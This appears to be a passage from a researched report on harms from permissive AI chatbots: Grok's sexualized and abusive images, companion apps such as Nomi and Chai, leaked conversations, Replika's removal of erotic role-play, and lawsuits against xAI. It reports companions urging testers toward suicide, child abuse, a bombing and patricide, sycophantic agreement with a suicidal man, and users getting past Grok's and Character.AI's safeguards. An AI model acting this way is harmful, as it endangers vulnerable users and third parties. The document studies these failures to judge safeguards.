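xAI's own figures come from a lawsuit it filed in July 2026 against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to turn them into explicit images. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, quotes the complaint's figures for 2026. xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year. It also said it had sent 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for suspected child abuse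 material, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and that these had led to at least 244 arrests.

If xAI is right about the arrests, its enforcement has done some good, since an arrest may stop someone who was also abusing children offline. A company that offers its model only as a download could not have made these reports.

The number of reports is much harder to interpret. It would rise if xAI got better at catching offenders or if more people used Grok to make CSAM. A report might concern a request that Grok refused or a picture that it produced, and the totals Brittain quotes don't separate the two. The totals are also hard to compare with CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images, because one report can cover several images and a picture of a child in a swimsuit may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

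According to Dupré, NCMEC said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked key information and were unusable. If that rate applied to all 73,604 reports, investigators could have used about 7,000 at most, but this is a rough estimate because Dupré doesn't give the period NCMEC was describing. Reports that police can't act on do little to protect children, and adding the missing details would improve enforcement without restricting lawful use of Grok.

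Outsiders would need monthly figures from xAI to judge whether Grok's safeguards work: the number of prohibited requests, the share Grok refused, and an estimate of the prohibited images the safeguards missed. A fall in missed images would be evidence that the safeguards work. Counts of suspensions and arrests mostly measure what happened after someone tried to make a prohibited image.

xAI's November statement, quoted by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, forbids these images and blames users for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some certainly did so. On 9 January CIR took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM with Grok, and 404 Media reported that month on a Telegram channel devoted to defeating Grok's restrictions.

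But that explanation doesn't fit most of what Grok posted on X around the new year. AI Forensics found that users got their images with simple requests, without needing to circumvent anything. Over half the requests in CIR's sample contained similar or repeated wording, which a basic filter could have caught, though the true share may be lower because CIR searched by keyword. The company's statement is about sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people. The company may not count a woman in a bikini as explicit, and if so, the statement leaves out the largest group of people who complained.

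### Principle or product design

xAI's permissiveness can't explain the surge by itself, because Grok had been willing to undress women since at least May 2025. As far as anyone has reported, the company adopted no new principle in the last week of December. It made editing easier, its owner advertised the result, and output rose fourteenfold. xAI may also have loosened a filter at the same time, since Fortune reported that Grok apparently began granting a large number of these requests only then.

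Websites built for undressing people are at least as permissive as Grok, and making such images is their whole purpose. Yet Oh found that the other five leading sites averaged 79 new images an hour, while Grok produced 6,700. Grok was free and already available to X's users, who only had to write a short reply. It also published each picture automatically, a combination that the University of Oxford singled out in its commentary on the episode.

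Grok's text has been permissive too, but it has not produced a comparable number of victims. One reason is that a frank answer to a question usually involves no third person, whereas an edited photograph has someone in it. Conversations also stay private unless the user shares them. That limits the harm, but it also means an outside researcher could not have counted dangerous text answers the way CCDH counted pictures.

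The lack of a content restriction helps explain why Grok made sexualized images at all, while the button, free access and public replies better explain how many it made. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same requests in the Reuters test, and the share of revealing images on X fell sharply after xAI tightened its rules. xAI could have kept all three features and still had Grok refuse to undress strangers.

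Such a refusal would also have been compatible with Musk's R-rated standard, which, as he first stated it, excluded real people.

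## Reported incidents on unfiltered companion apps

Conversations with companion apps are private, so outsiders learn of a failure only when a user, a tester, a bereaved family or a hacker makes a conversation public. The best-documented failures happened on Nomi, and each involved a tester who was in no danger. There is less evidence about cases in which someone was harmed. The best known of these, a death in Belgium in 2023, involved the app Chai, whose founders talked about making it engaging rather than about censorship.

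### Three testers on Nomi

Al Nowatzki, the podcaster whose Nomi companion, Erin, told him to kill himself, had finished an absurd story in which Erin was shot dead. Guo reports that Erin at first said it could no longer talk because it was dead, but did so when Nowatzki told it to speak from the afterlife. When he said he wanted to be where Erin was, it agreed. He then spelled out that this would mean killing himself, and it still agreed and suggested methods.

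The most damaging part of the exchange for Nomi is that Nowatzki restated the plan in plain words. A ghost story can excuse some morbid dialogue, but a human playing the other part would probably have stopped after that clarification.

He posted screenshots on the company's Discord server. A volunteer moderator removed them because of the subject and suggested a support ticket, so he used one to send the company his request for a helpline number. The company replied that it cared about suicide awareness but did not want "any censorship". Nobody answered his follow-up, and he lost access to the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

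He ran his second test in early February 2025 to find out whether the story or the personality he had chosen for Erin had caused the behavior. A companion on default settings behaved the same way, so neither was necessary. It sent him two unprompted messages. In the first, it told him outright to kill himself, and in the second, it called him brave and told him not to doubt himself.

Other users had already described similar conversations on the same server. In November 2023 one wrote that a companion had gone "all in" on a suicide pact, though it backed down when the user pressed it. The company could therefore have known about the problem 14 months before Nowatzki complained. It didn't directly answer when Guo asked what it had done about the earlier reports.

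Raffaele Ciriello, who researches AI companions at the University of Sydney, tested Nomi after an anonymous tip and described the results in The Conversation. He created a character described as a sexually submissive 16-year-old, selected the app's role-play and explicit modes, and posed as a 45-year-old man. In under 90 minutes, using the free version, he got the chatbot to lower the character's age to eight and advise him on kidnapping and abusing a child. When he pretended to feel guilty and suicidal, it encouraged him to kill himself. It also helped him plan a bombing in Sydney.

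The company called this a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt", meaning that Ciriello had tricked the model out of its restrictions, and said that anyone could easily do the same to every major model. But Ciriello had chosen modes that the app offered, and by his account the chatbot escalated his requests. The company also complained, with better reason, that The Conversation refused to give it the evidence. The editors sent a detailed summary but withheld the transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit their legal liability. Without the transcript, the company couldn't trace what went wrong, and readers can't judge how hard Ciriello pushed the chatbot.

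The third tester, Samuel McCarthy, recorded his screen. *We should kill him* (2025), from the Australian public broadcaster ABC, describes how he gave his companion an interest in violence and knives, then posed as a 15-year-old who hated his father. The chatbot urged him to kill his father. When McCarthy said this was real and his father was asleep upstairs, it told him how to do it. It also sent him sexual messages, saying it didn't care that he was underage. The interests he had chosen may explain the first reply, but they don't excuse what followed after he said the situation was real. RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025) reports that at least one outsider, the Queensland law lecturer Henry Fraser, had seen the whole transcript.

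### What Nomi has changed

In August 2025 the company's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, said that a "core AI update" had addressed many of the tactics Ciriello used. He called the earlier reports "likely outdated", according to *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025). ABC published McCarthy's recording a month later but didn't say when the conversation took place. It may have taken place before the update. The company didn't reply to ABC's questions about the conversation.

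*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the most detailed account of Nomi's safeguards. It summarizes what Nomi, Chai, Character.AI and Chub AI reported about July to September 2025. Nomi had seven employees, none of them dedicated to safety. It didn't check users' messages to its main in-house model for self-harm. Where it did detect self-harm, it still didn't direct the user to help, eight months after Nowatzki asked for a helpline number.

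Nomi had said AI must remain "unfiltered and uncensored", but it later restricted content by adding a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual abuse content and encouragement of self-harm. It also promised eSafety further age checks. The regulator didn't test any of the companies' answers, so how well the instruction works is unknown.

The instruction covers what the companion shouldn't say but doesn't direct suicidal users to help. eSafety didn't list crisis referrals among Nomi's improvements, although *CA SB243* now requires companion services to provide them for users in California.

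Age checks matter even for an app that calls itself adults-only, such as Nomi. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 0.3% had used it. That would be about 7,500 children nationally, but the estimate is based on roughly six respondents.

### The death linked to Chai

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) gives him the pseudonym Pierre. He was a health researcher with two young children and had become obsessed with climate change. His widow found the conversations on his computer and phone, and the newspaper read them.

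Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Pierre proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. In their last exchange, Eliza asked why he hadn't died sooner and whether he still wanted to join it.

His widow is convinced he would be alive without Eliza, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist he saw occasionally felt the same. They knew him, so their view deserves weight. But his troubles began about two years before his death, and his wife had taken him to an emergency department long before he found the app. He was already withdrawing from his family, so the hours he spent with Eliza could have been a symptom of his decline as well as a cause. The logs of what the chatbot told him during his crisis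 can't establish what he would have done without it.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares chatbots to violent video games, which research has found don't make the average player more violent. It suggests that the same may be true of chatbots, but that one without sound safeguards could still push a person with severe mental health problems toward violence. If so, a chatbot could contribute to individual deaths without measurably affecting most of its users.

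Chai's founders responded faster than Nomi's did. They told Vice they had "worked around the clock" to add a crisis message beneath unsafe conversations. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) tested the new version, which still supplied suicide methods when the tester explicitly asked for help to die. The crisis message was sensible, but Chai also needed a filter to block suicide methods.

The message Chai announced after the death may not have lasted either. eSafety found that two years later, in the third quarter of 2025, Chai wasn't directing users to help when it detected self-harm. Chai told eSafety that it hands such messages to a separate model that offers "resources and de-escalation", which conflicts with that finding unless Chai added the model later. It probably did, since eSafety lists real-time redirection among the improvements Chai made or planned after receiving eSafety's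 notice.

### Failures that need more than a filter

A filter on the chatbot's output could have stopped the worst replies in these cases without ending conversations about grief or despair, because suicide methods, instructions for abusing a child and sexual role-play with a child character are all recognizable from the text. Nomi told eSafety that it blocked certain keywords and descriptions to prevent users from creating underage characters. The description of Ciriello's character included her age, so either Nomi added that block after his test or the block missed an obvious case.

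A filter would not have fixed other failures, such as chatbots continuing a role-play after the user says the danger is real. This happened to both Nowatzki and McCarthy. Blocking all talk of murder would have ended McCarthy's conversation, but it would also have blocked every detective story on the app. A companion needs to be able to leave the story and respond to the person when a user signals that it is no longer fiction.

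Restricted chatbots have trouble with fiction too. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk. But Schwettmann, one of the researchers, said that during the work a friend showed her suicide fiction Claude was writing, in which it predicted how Schwettmann might react.

Chatbots agreeing with users is a harder problem because it can do harm without any forbidden words. Nowatzki called Nomi a "yes-and machine", after the improv rule that actors accept whatever their partner invents. A filter that searched for suicide methods would have let through Eliza's promise of life together in paradise, which contained no instructions. Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that chatbots' tendency to validate users can turn a suicidal impulse into action.

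Companions' tendency to agree with users probably comes in part from how companies train them. Chai's founders said they had optimized their model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". Chai, Nomi and Character.AI all told eSafety that they use people's past conversations to adjust their models. If users stay longer with a companion that agrees with them, training on what keeps them talking will produce more agreement. To counter this, a developer would have to reward the model for disagreeing when a user proposes something dangerous, and accept that some users will like it less.

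Proactive messages are the easiest of these failures to fix. A word filter would have caught the first message Nowatzki received but missed the second, which praised his courage without mentioning suicide. The second message was dangerous only because of what he had said the day before. Nomi could turn off unprompted messages for anyone who has recently mentioned suicide. That wouldn't restrict anything a user can ask or discuss, so even a company opposed to filters should be able to accept it.

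### What leaked conversations add

Data breaches have exposed many more conversations than testers have. In September 2024 a hacker took the records of Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service that ran on Dolphin models. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* reports 1.9 million email addresses, stored with the image prompts their owners had written. Many of the prompts described child sexual exploitation. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that many users were trying to make material depicting this on the site.

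A stolen database is in one way better evidence than a tester's screenshots, because it includes people who never meant to publish anything. It shows real demand for illegal content on an "uncensored" service, from more than a few provocateurs. But the prompts only record requests, which the service may have refused, and the figure of 1.9 million addresses doesn't measure how many people wrote such prompts.

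Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked. In *Weekly Update 421*, he says some users defended the prompts as "merely thoughts in someone's head". This defense resembles Voorhees's claim that speech between a person and a machine has no victim. It fails for any prompt about a real child, and a request sent to a company's server is not private in the way a thought is.

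The breaches themselves also harmed users. Muah.AI had promised "absolute privacy", as Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) points out. People who had broken no law found their sexual fantasies linked to their email addresses. Similar leaks followed:

- In October 2025 Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) described an unprotected server that exposed the intimate conversations of more than 400,000 people using Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat.
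- In April 2026 data on 106,362 users of MyLovely.AI, which generates sexual images and chat, appeared on a dark-web forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that it included email addresses and explicit pictures.

General-purpose AI apps leak private conversations too. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes one, Chat & Ask AI, that exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including questions about suicide. Unfiltered services attract more compromising conversations, so a leak can do more damage to each user, and their operators have a stronger reason than most to store as little data as possible.

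### How a case enters the record

A failure becomes public only if someone notices it, keeps the evidence and finds a person willing to publish it, so there is no record of users who get a bad answer, close the app and feel worse. Nowatzki had a podcast and Ciriello was an academic. Pierre's case became public because his conversations survived on his devices and his father-in-law wrote to an AI expert who had appeared on television. Other families go to lawyers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain, who brought the first wrongful-death cases against chatbot companies. Most of those cases concern products with restrictions.

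McLennan reports that a counselor in the Australian state of Victoria had a suicidal 13-year-old client who switched between more than 50 chatbots, one of which told him to kill himself. ABC couldn't verify this because of confidentiality. Unlike the Nomi tests, this case involves a real child at risk, but the report doesn't name the chatbot, so nobody can tell whether it had a filter.

Incident databases make such reports easier to find, but they reflect what the press chose to cover. The AI Incident Database's entry *Nomi Chatbots Reportedly Encouraged Suicide, Sexual Violence, Terrorism, and Hate Speech* lists five reports, which contain the evidence of two testers, Nowatzki and Ciriello. Two of the reports are the original articles about them, one is a reprint of Ciriello's, and two are news sites' summaries.

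The number of reports on an incident mostly measures press attention. The AI Incident Database has 28 reports on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, and seven on Pierre's death. *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, the database's entry on his death, shows that the first of those seven, from The Brussels Times, wrongly named ChatGPT in its headline. Chai's model was based on GPT-J, an open model from another developer.

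Incident databases can also record a test as an injury. The AI Incident Database's *Nomi AI Companion Allegedly Directs Australian User to Stab Father* names McCarthy among those allegedly harmed, though he was checking the app's safeguards. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry, *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), gives "Physical (death)" as a type of harm and describes the harms as "realized and documented", although no one had died. A death count based on the monitor's labels would therefore include one that never happened. Software wrote the assessment, and the OECD warns that it doesn't represent the organization's official views.

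The monitor also logged the regulator's findings as a separate incident in OECD's *AI Companion Chatbots Expose Australian Children to Harmful Content* (2026). That entry covers four services, including Nomi, and describes no particular event, so adding it to the others would count Nomi's failings again.

Companies' own figures are no easier to compare. eSafety asked each service how many user reports it had confirmed as breaches of its terms in three months:

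| Service | Safety staff | Confirmed reports about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 642 |
| Chai | 6.5 | 28 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 |
| Chub AI | 0 | None counted; its terms didn't mention self-harm |

Character.AI had the most restrictions and appears the most dangerous here, but it was also far larger. Guo gives 51 million downloads for Character.AI and 120,000 for Nomi, or about 1.3 and 1.7 confirmed reports per 100,000 downloads, respectively. With only two reports from Nomi, that difference isn't meaningful. Nomi's terms also didn't specifically prohibit suicide instructions, so a user who received them might not have had a breach to report.

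### How often the failures happen

Case reports are good evidence that a failure is possible. They can also show how a company treats a complaint, and Nomi's handling of Nowatzki's is informative even if his experience was rare. They are weak evidence of how often failures happen. Suppose one in a hundred conversations about suicide on Nomi went badly wrong. If 400 people each tested it once, about four would get an alarming result, and the other 396 would have nothing to publish. The same four stories would appear if only four people had tested it and it had failed every time.

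Nowatzki's second test is the best clue to which is closer to the truth. He already had his story when he went back to see whether the failure would happen again. At a 1% failure rate, he would have had a 1% chance of seeing it on that attempt. One repeat failure seen by one person can't establish the rate, but it makes a very low rate hard to believe for the version of Nomi then running.

The companies may not know the rate either. Nomi told eSafety that it no longer recorded the error rates of some of its detection tools and had never known those of others. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. A developer could get a usable estimate by running a fixed set of conversations, including long role-play, on fresh accounts after every update and counting all the results.

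A service that keeps no logs is even harder to assess, because the operator can't review a conversation that went wrong unless the user saved it. A low number of reported incidents on such a service would be weak evidence that it is safe. An operator can learn about failures without storing everyone's conversations by adding a button that lets users send it a single conversation, and having someone read what they send.

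## What users say, and what happened when filters changed

Surveys can reach people whose conversations with a chatbot went well, who rarely appear in incident reports. Most of this research concerns companion apps, especially Replika, which until February 2023 let subscribers role-play sexually with their companions. Less is known about people who run uncensored models, apart from what members of one Reddit community have said about privacy and control.

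### Why people choose permissive chatbots

Many people start using companion chatbots because they are lonely. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users (24%) gave loneliness as a reason, including one who had been alone in a hospital. Five others wanted help with anxiety, depression or phobias. None of these reasons requires a chatbot without filters. Some users in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* described large benefits, including a 57-year-old woman who said she had "blossomed". Others enjoyed the app but saw no effect on their lives.

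In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who tried Replika when the pandemic closed his business. His companion, Lily Rose, began as a friend, but the relationship quickly became romantic and then erotic. It lasted three years.

People also seek sexual content from services that forbid it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts about Character.AI, which filters such content. Some users wanted to explore fetishes they were curious about, and others described explicit scenes they had gotten past the filter. One worried that no human partner would ever match the chatbot.

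*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects accounts from people who felt they couldn't stop using chatbots. They liked exploring desires they feared other people would condemn. But they could also get exactly the scene they wanted at any time, which made the habit hard to break. Two of them used ChatGPT or GPT-4 for sexual stories, so using a restricted model did not protect them from compulsive use.

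Teenagers report a similar mix of benefits and harms. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posts described comfort, a chance to explore identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and companions that drifted into romance or sex when the user didn't want it. Users felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for signs of attachment and distress, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

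These studies cover romance and loneliness far more than writing novels or talking through trauma, although fiction is central to the argument against filters. People who post on Reddit also tend to have strong feelings for or against the product.

### Thirty users who credited Replika with preventing suicide

The best-known evidence that a companion app can save lives comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people chosen at random from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% of participants were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely.

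Thirty participants (3%) wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said Replika alone had "almost certainly" stopped them on at least one occasion. About half of all participants valued Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 37% reported no benefit.

Participants made few complaints. Two disliked Replika's sexual conversations, five objected to paying for upgrades, and one felt dependent on the app. But the survey couldn't include users who had died, and it left out anyone who had quickly deleted the app in disgust, because participants had to have used Replika for over a month.

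The 30 accounts deserve to be taken seriously, since these people had no obvious reason to invent them, but they can't provide a rate for all Replika users. Replika had almost 25 million users, and a rate of 3% would mean about 750,000 prevented suicide attempts, which is hard to believe. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have found another reason to live, or how many other users the app made worse.

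The accounts are also weak support for unfiltered companions, because Replika was permissive about sex but still had safeguards. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for some of its therapeutic conversations. In 2021 it detected keywords about suicide, depression and abuse and immediately referred the user to a crisis line. Nomi lacked that kind of crisis response when its companion encouraged a tester to kill himself.

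404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* criticized the survey for leaving out much of Replika's history. The app had changed substantially by the time the survey results appeared in January 2024, yet its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, was using the results to promote it. Users had also posted screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide or responding to suicidal thoughts with arousal. The article adds that the lead researcher runs an educational AI company, but reports no connection between it and Replika.

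The criticism about timing is a good reason not to use the survey to advertise a later version of the app, but it doesn't undermine what the students said about the version they used. The screenshots show that Replika sometimes did the opposite of what the 30 described, but nobody knows how many other conversations either the screenshots or the 30 accounts represent.

Complaints about sexual talk became more prominent later. According to Maples and colleagues, Replika was not programmed to start intimate relationships in late 2021. 404 Media reports that by early 2023 the company was advertising "spicy selfies" and some users said their companions had become sexually aggressive. One user who had found the app helpful for depression reported that a Replika later said it had dreamed of raping them.

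*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines reviews from Replika users with similar complaints. Many had wanted a friend or something like a therapist, and the chatbot offered them sexual pictures. They objected to sexual messages they hadn't asked for. Replika could have stopped its companions from starting sexual conversations while still letting adults ask for them. That would have helped these users without taking anything from Butterworth.

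### Companionship and loneliness

Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

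The 33% includes companionship from any AI system, so it doesn't measure use of permissive ones. General-purpose chatbots probably account for much of it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, all of which have many content restrictions.

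In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup warned that this doesn't show AI made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. For example, young people who had no trusted adult outside their family were more likely to lack friendships of any kind, and some may have turned to a chatbot for that reason. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations.

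Following the same people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months, and concludes that talking to chatbots didn't make them less lonely. Even in a study like this, something else in a person's life could change both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

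In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also spent more time socializing and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again.

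This is good evidence that AI use can affect loneliness, but not that AI friendship does, because most participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT. If AI use makes people lonelier by replacing those small contacts, a content filter would make no difference.

The result also casts doubt on users' accounts of their own social lives. In the Replika survey, about three times as many students said the app had encouraged their relationships with people as said it had displaced them. The students may have been right, but they had to guess what their social lives would have been like without the app, whereas Zhao and colleagues could compare two groups.

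### When Replika removed erotic role-play

When a company or government changes a policy, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare what happened before and after. The best-studied case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had responded to sexual advances now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject".

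*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. The researchers used AI models to classify each post's tone, and found posts about mental health by searching for a list of phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone".

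| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental-health phrases | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so the rise wasn't seasonal. The difference between the two years was 1.84 times the typical day-to-day variation (the effect size, *d*). The share of positive posts fell by nine points in 2023, whereas it had risen by four in 2022 (*d* = 2.07). A later Replika update, in June 2023, produced no comparable rise in negative posts, so users weren't simply reacting to the app being updated.

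Those effect sizes describe the mood of a forum on different days, so they don't show how much a typical user suffered, though they would be enormous in a study of individual patients. The researchers didn't follow the same people from January to February, and some of the increase may have come from unhappy users who had seldom posted before or who now posted many times.

The software overcounted sadness. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labeled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. Of those, 60 attributed it to the update's changes to the companion. Posts labeled joyful also increased, mostly because the software missed irony or counted posts celebrating ways around the filter.

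The mental-health figures are harder to interpret. Posts containing the phrases became five times as common but were still fewer than one in 150. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds. Erotic role-play was part of a paid subscription, and The Decoder reported that users said ads promising sexual content had attracted them. Some of the anger was therefore ordinary customer anger at losing something they had paid for.

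Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines, and users told PC Gamer that their sexual relationships with their AI companions had been lifelines for their mental health. It would be wrong to dismiss these people because their partners were software.

The filter was only one of several things that changed that month. Replika gave no warning, and users didn't know how long the change would last. In Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the researcher Rocha describes how scripted refusals, some in legal language, interrupted the chatbot's usual voice and made users feel its personality had changed. TheGamer also reported glitches, including a companion that called its user by another man's name and claimed to be in a relationship with him. Replika may also have adjusted its filters several times. The comparison is good evidence that the whole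 episode upset many users, but it doesn't show how much of that came from the ban on sexual content.

Replika partly reversed the change seven weeks later, on 24 March. De Freitas and colleagues' analysis of the removal ends in February, so it doesn't show whether users' mood improved after the reversal. If negative posts had fallen as sharply as they rose, the case against the filter would be stronger, though a quick apology might also have caused some of that fall.

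### Losing a feature and never having it

Losing something you were attached to is different from never having had it. Butterworth had spent three years with Lily Rose before the chatbot changed. Someone who downloads a companion app that has never allowed sexual role-play may be disappointed or choose another app, but they haven't lost a partner.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. They asked some to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them, and others that an update had changed nothing. The first group rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, and the second at 8. When the researchers added that users could return to the original companion, the first figure fell to 39.

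In a second experiment, users imagined an update that only made the companion better at understanding language. They still expected to mourn a little more than if nothing had changed (21 compared with 14). If even an improvement can feel like a loss, part of Replika users' distress probably came from the change itself. But these updates were imagined, and people are often poor judges of how they will feel.

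The users who answered such surveys were unusually attached to their companions. For another part of the project, the researchers recruited 101 people from Replika's Reddit communities. On average, these users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but not as close as to a family member. People who use a companion occasionally would probably be less upset by losing a feature.

The Replika episode shows that suddenly removing an intimate feature can hurt people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an app should offer such a feature. A company that starts without restrictions and adds them after a scandal will impose this loss on its most devoted users. Setting limits at launch avoids that, although some adults will miss out on something they would have valued.

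Replika's partial reversal created a better comparison than the removal did. The company restored erotic role-play only for people who had signed up before 1 February 2023. People who joined in the days just before and just after the cutoff were probably similar in most other ways, so a survey of both groups in the summer of 2023 could have shown whether having the feature made users happier or lonelier. The comparison would have been imperfect, because some of the later group joined during the uproar.

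Not every safeguard would feel like losing a partner. De Freitas and colleagues found that users considered removing erotic role-play a more fundamental change to their companion than removing its facial expressions. A helpline notice that appears outside the conversation, as a message from the company, doesn't change the companion's personality. It ought to cause much less distress than a companion that suddenly switches to legalistic language, though nobody tested such a notice in these experiments.

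The episode is also the best support for one argument for running models at home, which is that companies change their products without warning. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes earlier research on people who moved their companions to other services or to models on their own computers. Some wondered afterwards whether it was still the same companion. A downloaded model will at least stay the same, but that is true whether or not it has filters.

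### Character.AI's limits and ChatGPT's adult mode

Character.AI made a larger change than Replika did, but its effects are harder to measure. From 25 November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Young people could easily get around this by giving a false age, so a fall in the number of registered minors would include both teenagers who left and teenagers who stayed by claiming to be adults.

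Even perfect data on these users wouldn't isolate the effect of a filter, because Character.AI took away all open-ended conversation from teenagers, including conversations about homework or dragons. They might have become happier because they slept more, or less happy because they missed their characters. Comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change would help rule out other events that affected both groups, but it would still measure the effect of losing the whole activity.

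OpenAI has also tightened its rules for teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) says the company automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections, along with more parental controls and features to promote healthy use. Because OpenAI introduced these together, a change in teenagers' wellbeing couldn't be credited to any one of them.

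ChatGPT was expected to show what happens to users when a company loosens its filters. OpenAI had signaled that it might allow erotic content for adults once it could verify their ages. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the company had repeatedly delayed this "adult mode" and left it without a launch date. xAI did loosen Grok's rules and later tightened some of them, but researchers counted the images Grok made and did not measure how its users fared.

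If OpenAI launches an adult mode, it could give verified adults access in random order over a couple of months. Surveys comparing those who have access with those still waiting would show what adults gain or lose when a chatbot drops a restriction, without taking a companion away from anyone.

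## Lawsuits and regulators' actions

People whom Grok depicted in sexualized images have sued xAI, as have the city of Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon. So far, judges have mostly ruled on which court should hear a case and whether plaintiffs can stay anonymous. They have not yet decided whether xAI is responsible for the images, so the plaintiffs' accounts of how Grok worked are still allegations.

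| Who sued xAI | Filed (2026) | Court | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | 15 January | New York, now bound for Texas | Personal injury | In July a judge refused to delay the move to Texas |
| Four people using pseudonyms | 23 January | Federal, San Jose | Defective design, negligence, use of their likeness | In September a judge refused to pause or move the case |
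| Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by two other people | 16 March | Federal, San Jose | Child sexual abuse material, trafficking, defective design | In July they added Stability AI as a defendant |
| City of Baltimore | 24 March | City circuit court | Deceptive and unfair practices | Complaint filed |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh | 18 November | Federal, northern California | Distributing sexual images, defective design, negligence | Complaint filed |
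| Virginia | 23 November | Richmond circuit court | Deceptive practices | Complaint filed |
| Oregon | 23 November | Multnomah County circuit court | Deceptive and unconscionable practices | Complaint filed |

### The first class action

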